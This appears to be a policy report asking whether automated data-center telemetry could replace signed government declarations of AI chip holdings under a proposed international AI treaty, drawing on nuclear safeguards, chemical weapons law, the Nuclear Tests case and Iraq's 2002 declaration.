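# Can Automated Reporting Replace Signed State Declarations of AI Computing Capacity?

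## Two ways to report a country's AI chips

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Companies train their largest AI models on thousands of accelerators working together in data centers. Some proposals for an international agreement on AI would therefore begin with each government telling the others how many of these chips its country has and where they are.

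A government could report its AI chips in two ways. It could make a signed declaration, drawing up a list at intervals and submitting it under the agreement in its own name, much as states already declare nuclear facilities and chemical weapons plants. The government would then answer for the facts in the list. Or it could use an automated feed, in which machines in the data centers generate the figures and send them to a recipient without a person approving each message. The feed is faster than a declaration, which can be no more reliable than the office that compiled it, but it involves no promise by a government. Negotiators would have to decide whether the feed could take the declaration's place.

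### Why an agreement would count chips

Ideally, an agreement on dangerous AI would limit what finished systems can do, but nobody can predict a model's abilities with confidence before training it. Drafters instead use computation, which they can measure in advance. The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses.

The most detailed example is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization, want to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability because they think it could end in human extinction. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and place runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. The limit is severe, since training DeepSeek-V3,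 a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A limit on FLOP can be converted into a limit on chips because each chip performs a known number of operations per second. Chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator, or 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. Sixteen H100s working in 8-bit format at half their peak rate perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. They would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, which is largely why the draft exempts groups of 16 or fewer. At the same rate per chip, about 400 H100s would finish a prohibited run in a month.

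Scher and colleagues judge that sites with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, that it is unclear how easy sites with 1,000 are to find, and that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A building with 400 chips falls in the uncertain range. Satellite images and power records would expose giant data centers even without a declaration, so a declaration adds most at the sizes where outsiders cannot be sure they have found every site.

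Chips are also easier to count because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that the most advanced production depends on. An agreement could track new chips from the factory, but it would still have to find those that companies have already installed, and China has a domestic supply chain. Scher and colleagues also argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so adding many well-tracked chips would not make the older, unmonitored ones harmless.

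Counting chips has a weakness, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. A group of 16 chips that is harmless in one year would have to shrink to about five in the next to give the same assurance. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well, which is the most contentious part of the draft. Without that restriction, either the chip count will give less assurance every year or the reporting threshold will have to keep falling.

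However, counting chips does not commit anyone to a halt. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They concluded that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, using purpose-built monitoring hardware in the data centers and one jointly verified data center for confidential calculations. Even a mild rule about data centers is hard to check without a list of them, so much of what follows applies to agreements far less drastic than the draft.

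### What goes into the register

The compute register is the list a state declares. Under Article V of the draft, it covers every "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or the matching amount of memory. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, the links between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits a second, or they work together on the same job. Three ordinary eight-GPU servers in one building are enough to form a covered cluster. For each cluster, the state must give the location, the type and quantity of chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist, and the hardware that connects them.

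The state must count a broken or surplus chip as working until the treaty organization has coordinated the certification of its destruction. It must also gather its clusters into declared facilities that inspectors can reach, and it may not split a cluster to get below the threshold. Smaller groups of chips, however, stay out of the register, and the state need only make reasonable efforts to watch sales for signs that someone is assembling a new cluster. So the register would fall somewhat short of a country's total by design. Scher and colleagues do not expect many loose chips to remain once states have catalogued the clusters, but this is a guess, since nobody has counted them.

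The draft also attaches a clock to each duty:

| Duty | Timing |
|---|---|
| Submit the first register | Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force |
| Submit an updated register | At least every 90 days |
| Give notice of a planned transfer of chips, domestic or international | At least 14 days ahead; the transfer then needs approval |
| Give notice of an emergency transfer | As soon as practicable |
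| Accept verification of how declared clusters use their chips | Continuously, on site |
| Open a suspected site to a challenge inspection | Within 24 hours of the call for one |

Scher and colleagues considered staggered deadlines, with states declaring data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones after that. This would match how quickly inspectors could start work, but it would also give a state more time to hide its small sites, and the draft keeps the single 120-day deadline.

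The operator, the company or body that runs a data center, knows which chips it has installed. A national authority, the government office responsible for the declaration, would collect the figures from operators. The draft gives this duty to each state and leaves open which office carries it out. According to Scher and colleagues, the state could legally require operators to report any cluster above 16 H100s, use distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centers, and involve the police where smuggling seems likely. The state then submits the register to a verification body, the organization or treaty partner that receives and checks declarations. In the draft this is the Coalition Technical Body, which must pass everything it receives, including third countries' registers, to the United States and China unfiltered so that both can run their own checks.

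Article V uses the word "submit" and does not mention a signature, but the register is in substance a signed declaration, because the state itself submits it and owes the other parties an accurate one. Article X protects whistleblowers who report violations, including "falsification of declarations". The register must be both correct, meaning that what the state declared is true, and complete, meaning that the state left out nothing it should have declared. Completeness is much harder to check. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

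### Feeds, and a word with two meanings

Data centers already collect much of the data an automated feed would carry. Monitoring software, such as Nvidia's commercial Fleet Intelligence service, reads each chip's identity, power draw, temperature and workload and sends the readings to the operator's control room. Under a treaty, the readings would also go to the national authority or directly to the verification body. Other readings could come from cameras or from meters on the power supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities for the United Nations system, already collects some of its data this way. Scher and colleagues cite the agency's figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and about 400 radiation and other sensors around the world.

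"Attestation" has two meanings. In law and administration, it is a person's formal statement that something is true, so a government that vouches for its chip count could be said to attest to it. In computer security, cryptographic attestation is something a device does. An accelerator with this feature holds a secret key that its owner should not be able to extract. On request, the chip sends a message with its identity and a digital fingerprint of its configuration, signed with the key, and the recipient checks the signature against records from the chip's maker. This signature only authenticates the message; it does not show that any official has reviewed the contents, and it does not bind the government. In technical papers that propose remote attestation as a way to verify an AI treaty, the term refers to the device's message.

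Scher and colleagues do not think a treaty can rely on remote attestation yet, because the technique is still in its early stages. They expect that owners could get around it if nobody knew where the chips were, for instance by declining to install the necessary firmware update. Drawing on a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, they estimate that such mechanisms need two to five years of development before they could withstand a capable state trying to cheat undetected. That work had barely begun when they repeated the forecast, and it could easily take longer. They conclude that inspectors need physical access in the meantime.

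### The draft asks for both

Despite that caution, the draft includes many kinds of automated monitoring. Article VII requires states to accept continuous on-site verification of chip use at every declared cluster. The possible methods it lists include tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and mechanisms on the chips themselves, some of which could switch a chip off remotely. It also lists methods that rely on people, such as stationing inspectors in the building, having operators declare what their chips are computing, and rerunning some of that work to check the declarations. If the Coalition Technical Body decides that none of these methods gives enough assurance at a site, the chips there must be shut down.

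The running model contains a signed register, updated every 90 days, and a continuous stream of machine data. The register lists how many chips a state has and where, while the monitoring is meant to establish that nobody is using them for prohibited training. But a system that monitors every declared cluster around the clock would also detect chips arriving and leaving, so it is fair to ask why a state should keep sending a list. Article V does not link the two. A state must update its register every 90 days whether or not anything has changed, and no sensor reading obliges it to update sooner.

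The draft lets automation replace some human inspection only at facilities that matter for national security. There, it allows more automated verification and less physical access for foreign inspectors, but leaves the register unchanged.

### Where the talks stand

No treaty in force appears to require a state to declare its AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist. The only negotiation of comparable importance, between the United States and China, has so far covered other subjects.

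In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal did not include chip export controls. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a dialogue on AI, which it called "super intelligence", and a communication channel for incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

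An incident channel is much more limited than a register. It carries a message only when something has gone wrong and one side chooses to call, and it doesn't show either side what the other owns. Even so, it has been slow to appear. In mid-November VOA (2026), the US government's broadcaster, relayed a Reuters report that the mechanism was not yet operational and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked whether the text even defines an incident and who would be at each end of the line, in written comments to the news agency AFP quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

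The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work. On November 20 Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. According to an NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when negotiations would take place or how the two countries would apply them. The guardrails could in principle include a chip count, but no public information suggests that they will. The United States was also acting unilaterally on chips. On November 16, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department took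 steps to tighten Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in data centers abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

In the latest news, from December, the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays the South China Morning Post, describes the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said at a forum in Hong Kong that the two sides should agree on what counts as an AI accident and decide which incidents they must report.

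Shortly before Shenzhen, the United States also signed a declaration on secure AI supply chains with nine other countries, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. According to VOA, the declaration commits them to act together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. VOA does not mention any requirement that they tell one another what chips they hold.

### What the choice depends on

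If a group of states agreed to count chips, they could copy the draft's calendar of registers or rely on the data center feeds instead. The choice depends largely on what obligations a government takes on when it signs a list, and on whether sensor readings can create the same obligations. Sensors also report only on the places where someone installed them, so the feeds would miss any site that a state has concealed.

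A register that is up to 90 days old may be good enough for some purposes and useless for others, depending on how quickly a state could move or repurpose its chips. If speed matters, states could combine the two arrangements. A change in the automated feed could oblige a government to submit a signed update, or a government could sign figures that a machine had produced. These two designs assign responsibility differently.

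The hardest cases arise when the two sources conflict. If a register lists 50,000 accelerators at a site and the feed shows 46,000, the sensors may have failed, the operator may have made a clerical error, or 4,000 chips may have left the site. An agreement that relied on the feed alone would have to settle in advance who must explain the gap, who controls the feed, and what happens if the feed stops.

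## What a state's signature does

A government that submits a compute register carries out a duty under the agreement and vouches for the list as its own statement. It claims that the list is complete as well as correct, so a missing site can put the government in breach even if nobody has misused a chip. To compile the list, it has to find out what its companies own, and its leaders risk some of their credibility on the answer. An automated feed can deliver the figures, but even a well-drafted clause could give it only some of these other functions.

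No treaty on AI chips is in force, so the evidence comes from nuclear and chemical weapons agreements, international case law, and Iraq's 2002 weapons declaration.

### The duty to report

Nuclear law has the most developed reporting duties. States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) establishes that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The model for their agreements with the agency is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153 after its document number. Under this model, each state keeps books on its nuclear material. It divides its plants into "material balance areas" with separate accounts, measures what enters and leaves each one, and takes a physical inventory to check the books. It then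 reports to the agency from these records:

| Report | What the state must supply | When |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | All nuclear material subject to safeguards | Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect |
| Inventory change report | Each change in stock, with a note explaining it | Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred |
| Material balance report | Opening stock, changes and closing stock for one area, compared with a physical count, and any material unaccounted for | Within 30 days of the count |
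| Special report | A possible loss above an agreed limit, or an unexpected change in containment that makes unauthorized removal possible | Without delay |
| Amplification or clarification | Answers to the agency's questions about any earlier report | At the agency's request |

Machines could produce much of the initial, change and balance reports, which consist largely of figures. If negotiators wrote the duty as "provide these data continuously", a working feed would fulfil it. A special report is harder to automate. A state must file one when an incident leads it "to believe that there is or may have been loss" of material. A sensor can register a broken seal or a fall in weight, but officials must decide whether they think material is missing, and as soon as they think so, they must tell the agency. When a figure looks odd, the agency can also ask the government for clarification, and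 the government is obliged to answer. If the agency had just a feed, it could ask only the operator, who has no obligations under the treaty.

A deadline also makes a failure to report easy to establish. Nobody needs to measure anything to see that a report due on April 30 has not arrived. This is why Iran's missing reports to the IAEA have become a dispute in their own right.

INFCIRC/153 makes nuclear material accounting the measure "of fundamental importance" and treats containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras, as complementary. That ranking may partly reflect the limits of instruments in 1972, but the document also allowed for better technology. It told the IAEA to use instruments at strategic points as far as "present or future technology permits" and let it install its own equipment, while keeping the state's accounting records central.

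The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also imposes a duty that an automated feed could not fulfill. Within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it, a state must declare any chemical weapons it has, with their locations and quantities, or declare that it has none. Under automated reporting, the verification body would receive no data from a country with no covered chip clusters, because there would be nowhere to install sensors, and none from a country that had hidden all of its clusters. A signed statement of "none" at least distinguishes a government that has made a claim from one that has stayed silent.

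### Finding out what companies own

A government has to gather information before it can declare it, so most of the work behind a signed declaration happens in the country's ministries and company offices, long before the document reaches an international body. INFCIRC/153 requires the state to build a national system of accounting and control, with procedures for estimating measurement errors, investigating differences between amounts shipped and received, and keeping records for at least five years. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise requires each member to set up a national authority and to send in yearly declarations about parts of its civilian chemical industry.

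For AI chips, this work would include collecting and checking the operators' figures, which the draft leaves to each state. An automated feed could bypass it by sending a chip's readings straight to the verification body. That would be quicker and would give officials fewer opportunities to falsify the numbers. However, the government would then have little reason to look for chips that send nothing, and it might know less about its own data centers than a foreign organization did.

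The verification body would also lose a way to catch errors. In nuclear safeguards, the agency verifies the findings of the state's own accounting system, partly by taking independent measurements, and can look for differences between the two sets of figures. If an automated feed replaced the state's books, only one set would remain, and an error in the feed would be much harder to notice.

### Whose statement it is

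The leading case on how a government's words bind it began in 1973, when Australia asked the International Court of Justice to stop French nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. While the case was under way, French officials announced that the tests of summer 1974 would be the last above ground. They said this in a presidential communiqué, at a press conference, on television and, less directly, before the UN General Assembly. Australia's attorney-general told his country's Senate that France had given Australia no legal protection if a later French government changed its mind.

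The International Court of Justice (1974) held that a public declaration binds a state if the state intended to be bound, even if no other state accepts it or replies. Whether the declaration was spoken or written made no essential difference. But the court said that judges should narrowly interpret statements that limit a state's freedom. It found that France had bound itself, so it dismissed the case as having no remaining purpose and never decided whether France's nuclear tests were legal. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the judgment, suggests that the nuclear powers might well have ignored an unfavorable ruling.

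The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of legal experts, condensed this and later cases into ten guiding principles. A declaration binds a state only if someone with the power to commit the state makes it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that power because of their office, and a state can authorize other officials within their own fields. The commission described a 1952 note in which Colombia's foreign minister recognized Venezuelan sovereignty over a group of islands. The note later became void under Colombian law because he had lacked the authority to write it, but Colombia has not challenged the commitment internationally. Under the principles, a declaration must also be clear and specific to bind a state, and the state cannot then revoke it arbitrarily.

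These rules apply to a compute register only by analogy. The commission covered declarations that states make freely and left out acts that rest on an express authorization in international law. France made a promise about its future conduct, whereas a register is a statement of fact that a treaty obliges the state to make, so its legal force would come from the treaty. The analogy still shows that the physical signature matters very little, as long as an authorized official has spoken for the state in terms clear enough to hold the state to.

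An automated feed has no official whose signature commits the state. Its data come from a machine that a private company usually owns, and international law does not ordinarily treat a company's conduct as the state's own. Cryptographic attestation does not change this. The International Law Commission has noted, however, that informal conduct, and sometimes even silence, can bind a state if others reasonably rely on it. A government that let a feed run for years and cited it in negotiations might therefore have trouble disowning the figures later. But its opponents would have to win that argument in each dispute, while a treaty clause would settle it beforehand.

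### Correct and complete

Suppose a state declares 40 data centers. Inspectors could visit all of them, count the chips and confirm that the register is correct, but still not know whether the state has a forty-first. Evidence about undeclared sites has to come from elsewhere, such as factory records, satellite images, electricity consumption or a whistleblower. Scher and colleagues would combine all of these with mandatory reporting and challenge inspections to locate existing chips.

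The two questions also differ in how much proof they need. Finding one hidden building disproves a claim of completeness, but no number of searches that find nothing can prove it. Harack and colleagues call this the "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims". They distinguish cooperative verification, in which a state helps others check its conduct, from unilateral verification, in which others use satellites or intelligence without its help. Checking completeness depends heavily on unilateral methods, because a state that is hiding a site will not help others find it.

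Under the model safeguards agreement, a state's initial report covers all material subject to safeguards, and the agency has the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all of it. But the agreement excludes mining and ore processing, and a state can ask for exemptions for small quantities, such as up to one kilogram of plutonium in total. The draft's size threshold for clusters would similarly exclude small clusters of chips.

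INFCIRC/153 also keeps some of a state's obligations in force when inspections stop. A state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that its treaty commitments allow, such as submarine fuel. The agency then stops checking the material while it is in that use, but the state must promise not to use it for weapons during that time and must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition. Governments would almost certainly want similar treatment for some military data centers. A state might refuse an automated feed from such a site because it could reveal when the armed forces were running large computations, but still agree to sign a declaration of the number of chips inside.

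By signing, a state adds to any feed the claim that it has no clusters other than those reported. Other governments may not believe this, but if they later find an unreported cluster with 2,000 chips, the state cannot say that it was never asked.

### Iraq's declaration of 2002

The best-known attempt to make a false declaration a breach in itself involved Iraq and ended in the 2003 war. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq disclosing and giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. Iraq's disclosures over the following years were inaccurate and incomplete, and international inspections had stopped by the end of 1998.

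On November 8, 2002, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441 (reprinted in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations*, 2002). The council found Iraq already in "material breach", a violation grave enough that other parties may be released from their own obligations, and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of all its weapons programs. It also had to declare the chemical, biological and nuclear work that it described as civilian, so it could not omit a factory by calling it a fertilizer plant.

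Under paragraph 4, "false statements or omissions" in the declaration "and" a failure to comply and cooperate fully would be a further material breach. Read literally, the "and" means that a false declaration was a further breach only if there was also some failure to cooperate. The summary at the top of the UN's press release omits this condition and describes any false statement or omission as a breach. The resolution also left open who would decide whether a statement was false. Inspectors were to report to the council, which would meet to assess the situation. China and Russia stressed that only the inspection bodies had the authority to report violations. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, agreed that the text contained no "hidden triggers" for war, but added that it did not stop any country from acting to defend itself.

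The resolution also provided for data feeds. In an annexed letter that the council made binding on Iraq, the heads of the inspection bodies reserved the right to install sensors and cameras that would send data directly to Baghdad, New York and Vienna. Iraq was to protect the equipment and build antennas for it. The council still wanted the declaration because these instruments could watch the sites that inspectors knew about, but only Iraq could disclose what else existed.

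Iraq submitted its declaration on December 7, a day before the deadline. In its 12,000 pages, Iraq claimed to have no current weapons programs, according to the National Security Archive, a US research institute. On December 19 Hans Blix, head of the UN inspection commission, gave the Security Council a preliminary assessment. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq* (Blix 2002), he acknowledged some new material, including details of missile projects and an air force document about the use of chemical weapons in the war with Iran. But he said that his commission could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's claim. He told reporters the same day that the declaration offered relatively little evidence (IAEA 2002).

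The United States acted before there was a firmer finding. PBS NewsHour (2002) reported that alleged inaccuracies in the declaration led it to declare Iraq in material breach. In January 2003 Blix told the council that Iraq had opened every site his inspectors wanted to see, promptly in all cases but one. But "it is not enough to open doors," he said, according to UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003), and he repeated that the declaration had left many questions unanswered.

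The United States and Britain then drafted a further resolution, published by CBS News, noting that Iraq had submitted a declaration "containing false statements and omissions" and had failed to cooperate fully. This wording matched both halves of paragraph 4. They withdrew the draft without a vote when it became clear that it would not pass, and the invasion began in March 2003.

The declaration's main claim was largely true. The Iraq Survey Group, which had more than 1,200 members, searched the country after the invasion. Its head, Charles Duelfer, reported in October 2004 that he had found no evidence that Iraq produced weapons of mass destruction after 1991. Iraq had no chemical or biological stockpiles when the war began, and its nuclear capabilities were deteriorating, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. was 'almost all wrong' on Iraq threat, report says*. According to the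 Arms Control Association's summary of the findings, Iraq appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 and abandoned its research program after 1996. PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Report Shows Saddam Had No WMD* (2004) reported that Duelfer also concluded that Saddam Hussein still wanted weapons of mass destruction and intended to obtain them. However, the Security Council had asked Iraq to list its programs and stocks, and this finding concerns only his intentions.

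An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004) went further and called the declaration the most accurate compilation of data on Iraq's weapons programs, better even than Duelfer's report. The article is a polemic by an opponent of the war, and it does not address Blix's complaint that Iraq had supplied too little evidence for anyone to tell whether its claims were true.

The American and British case against Iraq depended on a circular argument. Only those already sure that Iraq had weapons could call its denial false, and they could then cite the false declaration as proof of a breach. The rule against false statements required a reliable way to establish falsehood, and in December 2002 nobody had one. More cameras would not have helped, because cameras at known sites would have recorded no weapons production whether Iraq had disarmed or moved the work elsewhere.

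INFCIRC/153 handles this kind of uncertainty better. The IAEA's governing board can find that the agency "is not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons, without finding that the state has lied, and can then refer the matter as far as the Security Council. Before acting, the board must give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance. Blix's report that he could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's claim would have fitted the "not able to verify" category. Resolution 1441 had no such category, so governments that wanted to act could treat an unproven declaration as a false one.

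A chip register would be easier to judge in one respect, because declared chips still exist and inspectors can count them, whereas Iraq had to prove that it had destroyed weapons a decade earlier, often without surviving records. But a state accused of having undeclared chips would be in Iraq's position, because if it had none, it would have nothing to show inspectors.

### A leader's credibility

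Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the political damage, mostly at home, that leaders suffer when they publicly commit to something and then fail to do it. In theory, a leader who signs a false register would risk this damage. The French president took a similar risk in 1974 when he told a press conference that the atmospheric tests were ending, and the court gave weight to his having said so publicly.

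Routine declarations probably carry much less of this weight. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency must keep what it learns about a state's nuclear material confidential, apart from summaries that its board can publish if the states concerned agree. Voters never see the reports. Officials below minister can submit them, and a president may not know what they contain. A register of AI chips would be at least as sensitive, since it would show foreign governments where a country's most valuable computers are. If a new version were due every 90 days, signing it would soon become a clerical task.

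The Iraqi case also offers little support for the idea. Saddam Hussein had little credibility left to lose with Washington and did not depend on voters. A signature constrains leaders most where courts, a free press and an opposition can punish a lie, so the same document may bind one party to a treaty much more tightly than another.

An automated feed puts even less responsibility on a government than a signed register does. Leaders don't announce sensor readings, and if a reading is wrong, the government can blame the supplier or the data center. The difference is small when nobody outside a few ministries will read the register. It would be larger if a head of government had to sign the first register in public or answer in person for a serious gap.

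### Counting the feed as the state's statement

Negotiators could try to close most of these gaps with a one-sentence treaty clause providing that data from an approved sensor at a declared site count as a declaration by the state where the site is located. Nothing in the case law seems to prevent this. The International Court of Justice asked whether a state intended to be bound and gave little weight to form, and ratifying such a clause would clearly show that intention.

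Under the clause, a government could no longer dismiss a reading as a private company's business. If an operator tampered with a sensor, the state would have made a false statement, so it would have a strong reason to police its operators. The feed would also fulfil the reporting duty continuously, without the delay of a quarterly list.

If an automated feed counted as a state's declaration, a faulty sensor would mean that the state had declared something untrue. States would therefore insist on a right to correct the readings, and to use it they would need officials to compare the feed with the operators' records and approve changes. This would bring back some of the paperwork the feed was supposed to abolish.

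Under the clause, the state would still not be promising that the feed is complete. If sensors count 46,000 accelerators at a site, the state has declared that number for that site but has said nothing about a warehouse in another province. A court that followed the Nuclear Tests judgment would read the clause restrictively and would be unlikely to infer that promise.

Drafters could add a second sentence, under which each state would guarantee that every covered cluster was connected to the feed. This would create a duty to connect them all, which is different from a statement that the state has done so. Tax returns illustrate the difference. In many countries employers report wages directly to the tax office, and the law already obliges everyone to pay tax on all income, but taxpayers may still have to sign a return that covers any other income. The return makes them consider on a particular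 date whether they had any, and it removes the excuse that they forgot.

If a state guaranteed when it ratified the treaty that its list of data centers was complete, the guarantee would have to cover data centers that had not been built yet. Three years later, the government might not have checked whether a new company had built one without connecting it to the reporting system. The other parties would need someone to check again and confirm that the list was still complete, and that confirmation would be a signed declaration.

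### The case that signatures are overrated

Past cases support critics of signed declarations, because signatures neither prevented lies nor made the truth more convincing. Iraq signed false and incomplete declarations in the 1990s. Inspectors found that North Korea's first report to the IAEA in 1992 did not match their own measurements, and Syria left parts of its program out of its chemical weapons declaration. All three states lied despite an explicit duty to tell the truth. When Iraq later submitted a declaration whose central claim was largely accurate, its main adversaries refused to believe it.

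The critics can add that governments that distrust one another do not rely on signatures. Scher and colleagues say they centered their draft on verification because the parties lack trust in one another. The draft already confines covered clusters to declared facilities, so a state with a hidden data center would be in breach even if it had never signed a register. A declaration may therefore seem to add only a second offense.

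A false declaration limits what a government can say in its defense. Hidden chips could belong to a smuggler or to a company that ignored the law, and a state that had only promised to prevent such clusters could claim to be a victim too. A state that had also signed a register as complete would have to explain why its search missed the site. The omission would not prove bad faith, but it would narrow the argument to questions that inspectors can investigate: whom the national authority asked, which sales records it checked, and what its officials knew. The same is true of the historical cases. Inspectors could show that North Korea had something to explain because it had declared figures that they could test. An automated feed limited to the sites that North Korea chose to declare would have been accurate but would have given inspectors much less evidence to investigate.

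This defense works only if there is outside evidence to check the declaration against. Without it, a signed claim of completeness gives almost no assurance, and a feed from known sites would give more. The critics are also right that harsh penalties can backfire. A register with 500,000 serial numbers and an error rate of one in a thousand would contain 500 false entries. If every false statement were a breach, an honest government that discovered these errors would have a reason not to report them. INFCIRC/153 lets states correct their material balance reports later. A compute treaty would need a similar allowance, along with a test that distinguishes a mistyped serial number from an omitted building.

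## What a feed can report and what it cannot

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service already collects readings automatically from AI chips in customers' data centers and displays them on a website, mainly so that operators can find overheated, faulty or idle machines. Nvidia did not design it for a treaty, but a message to a verification body would have to pass through much the same stages, so the service gives a fairly concrete idea of what a treaty feed could prove.

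### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as an optional program that customers would install themselves. It said that its GPUs have no tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors in the hardware, so the monitoring depends on software. Nvidia released the service to all customers in May 2026, free of charge.

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads the power draw, temperature, clock speed, utilization and error codes of every GPU, along with the state of the server's processor, disk and network. It sends these readings, known as telemetry, to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia (2026), the agent uses less than 1 percent of the processor's time and can't change anything on the server. Nvidia publishes the source code so that customers can see what the agent collects. A new machine takes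 about one to five minutes to appear on the service's list of machines, according to *Inventory*, Nvidia's guide for operators.

The service also uses cryptographic attestation to check, once a day or on demand, whether each GPU is genuine and runs unaltered firmware. This check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On the older Hopper generation, the service collects telemetry without attestation. Fleet Intelligence therefore cannot authenticate the H100, a Hopper chip that serves as the unit for counting all other accelerators.

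Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia's own cloud contains more than that, since the company says it drew on experience with "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs there. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the computing capacity of more than 15 million H100s. Even if the average covered GPU had the capacity of three H100s, the service would cover about 2 percent of that total, and the world's stock has grown since.

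Coverage may now rise quickly. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in the region had to join to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPU capacity) outside the United States. The aim is to combat smuggling, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Stanciuc's *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (2026) reports that the records will support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that enforces export controls.

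TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia's announcement gave no starting date and did not explain how the company would establish a chip's location in an audit. The announcement also disclosed no penalties for companies that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The requirement does not cover American cloud companies, or firms and governments that run their own chips.

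### From the chip to the verification body

Suppose a server with eight Blackwell GPUs has to report to a verification body. Nvidia's *Architecture* describes the path of each reading from sensors on the GPU, which measure power draw and temperature, through the GPU's driver and Nvidia's management software to the agent. At that point, the reading is only as reliable as the sensor and the software that handled it. If the management software stops, the agent loses the GPU readings that depend on it but can keep reporting on the rest of the server. The verification body could then see a healthy server with nothing recorded about its GPUs.

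Nvidia's launch post describes a signature for the measurements that a Blackwell GPU takes of its own firmware and configuration, but not for the telemetry. A valid signature is strong evidence that a real Nvidia GPU produced the measurements. It gives no assurance about the agent's power readings, because they pass through software on a computer the operator controls. Publishing the agent's code lets customers check that it collects no secrets, but an operator could still alter a copy to report invented temperatures and workloads.

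Someone who extracted the secret key from a GPU could use another device to sign replies in its place. An operator could also save a valid signed reply and send it again after moving the GPU. To prevent this reuse, the recipient sends a new random number with each request, and the GPU has to include that number in what it signs.

The agent then relays the message over an encrypted connection. The operator must first create an enrollment token in its Nvidia account and give it to the agent. Encryption protects the message from outsiders in transit, and the operator cannot change the signed evidence without the recipient noticing. But because the connection starts on the operator's own machine, the operator can easily withhold or delay that evidence, for example by changing one firewall rule.

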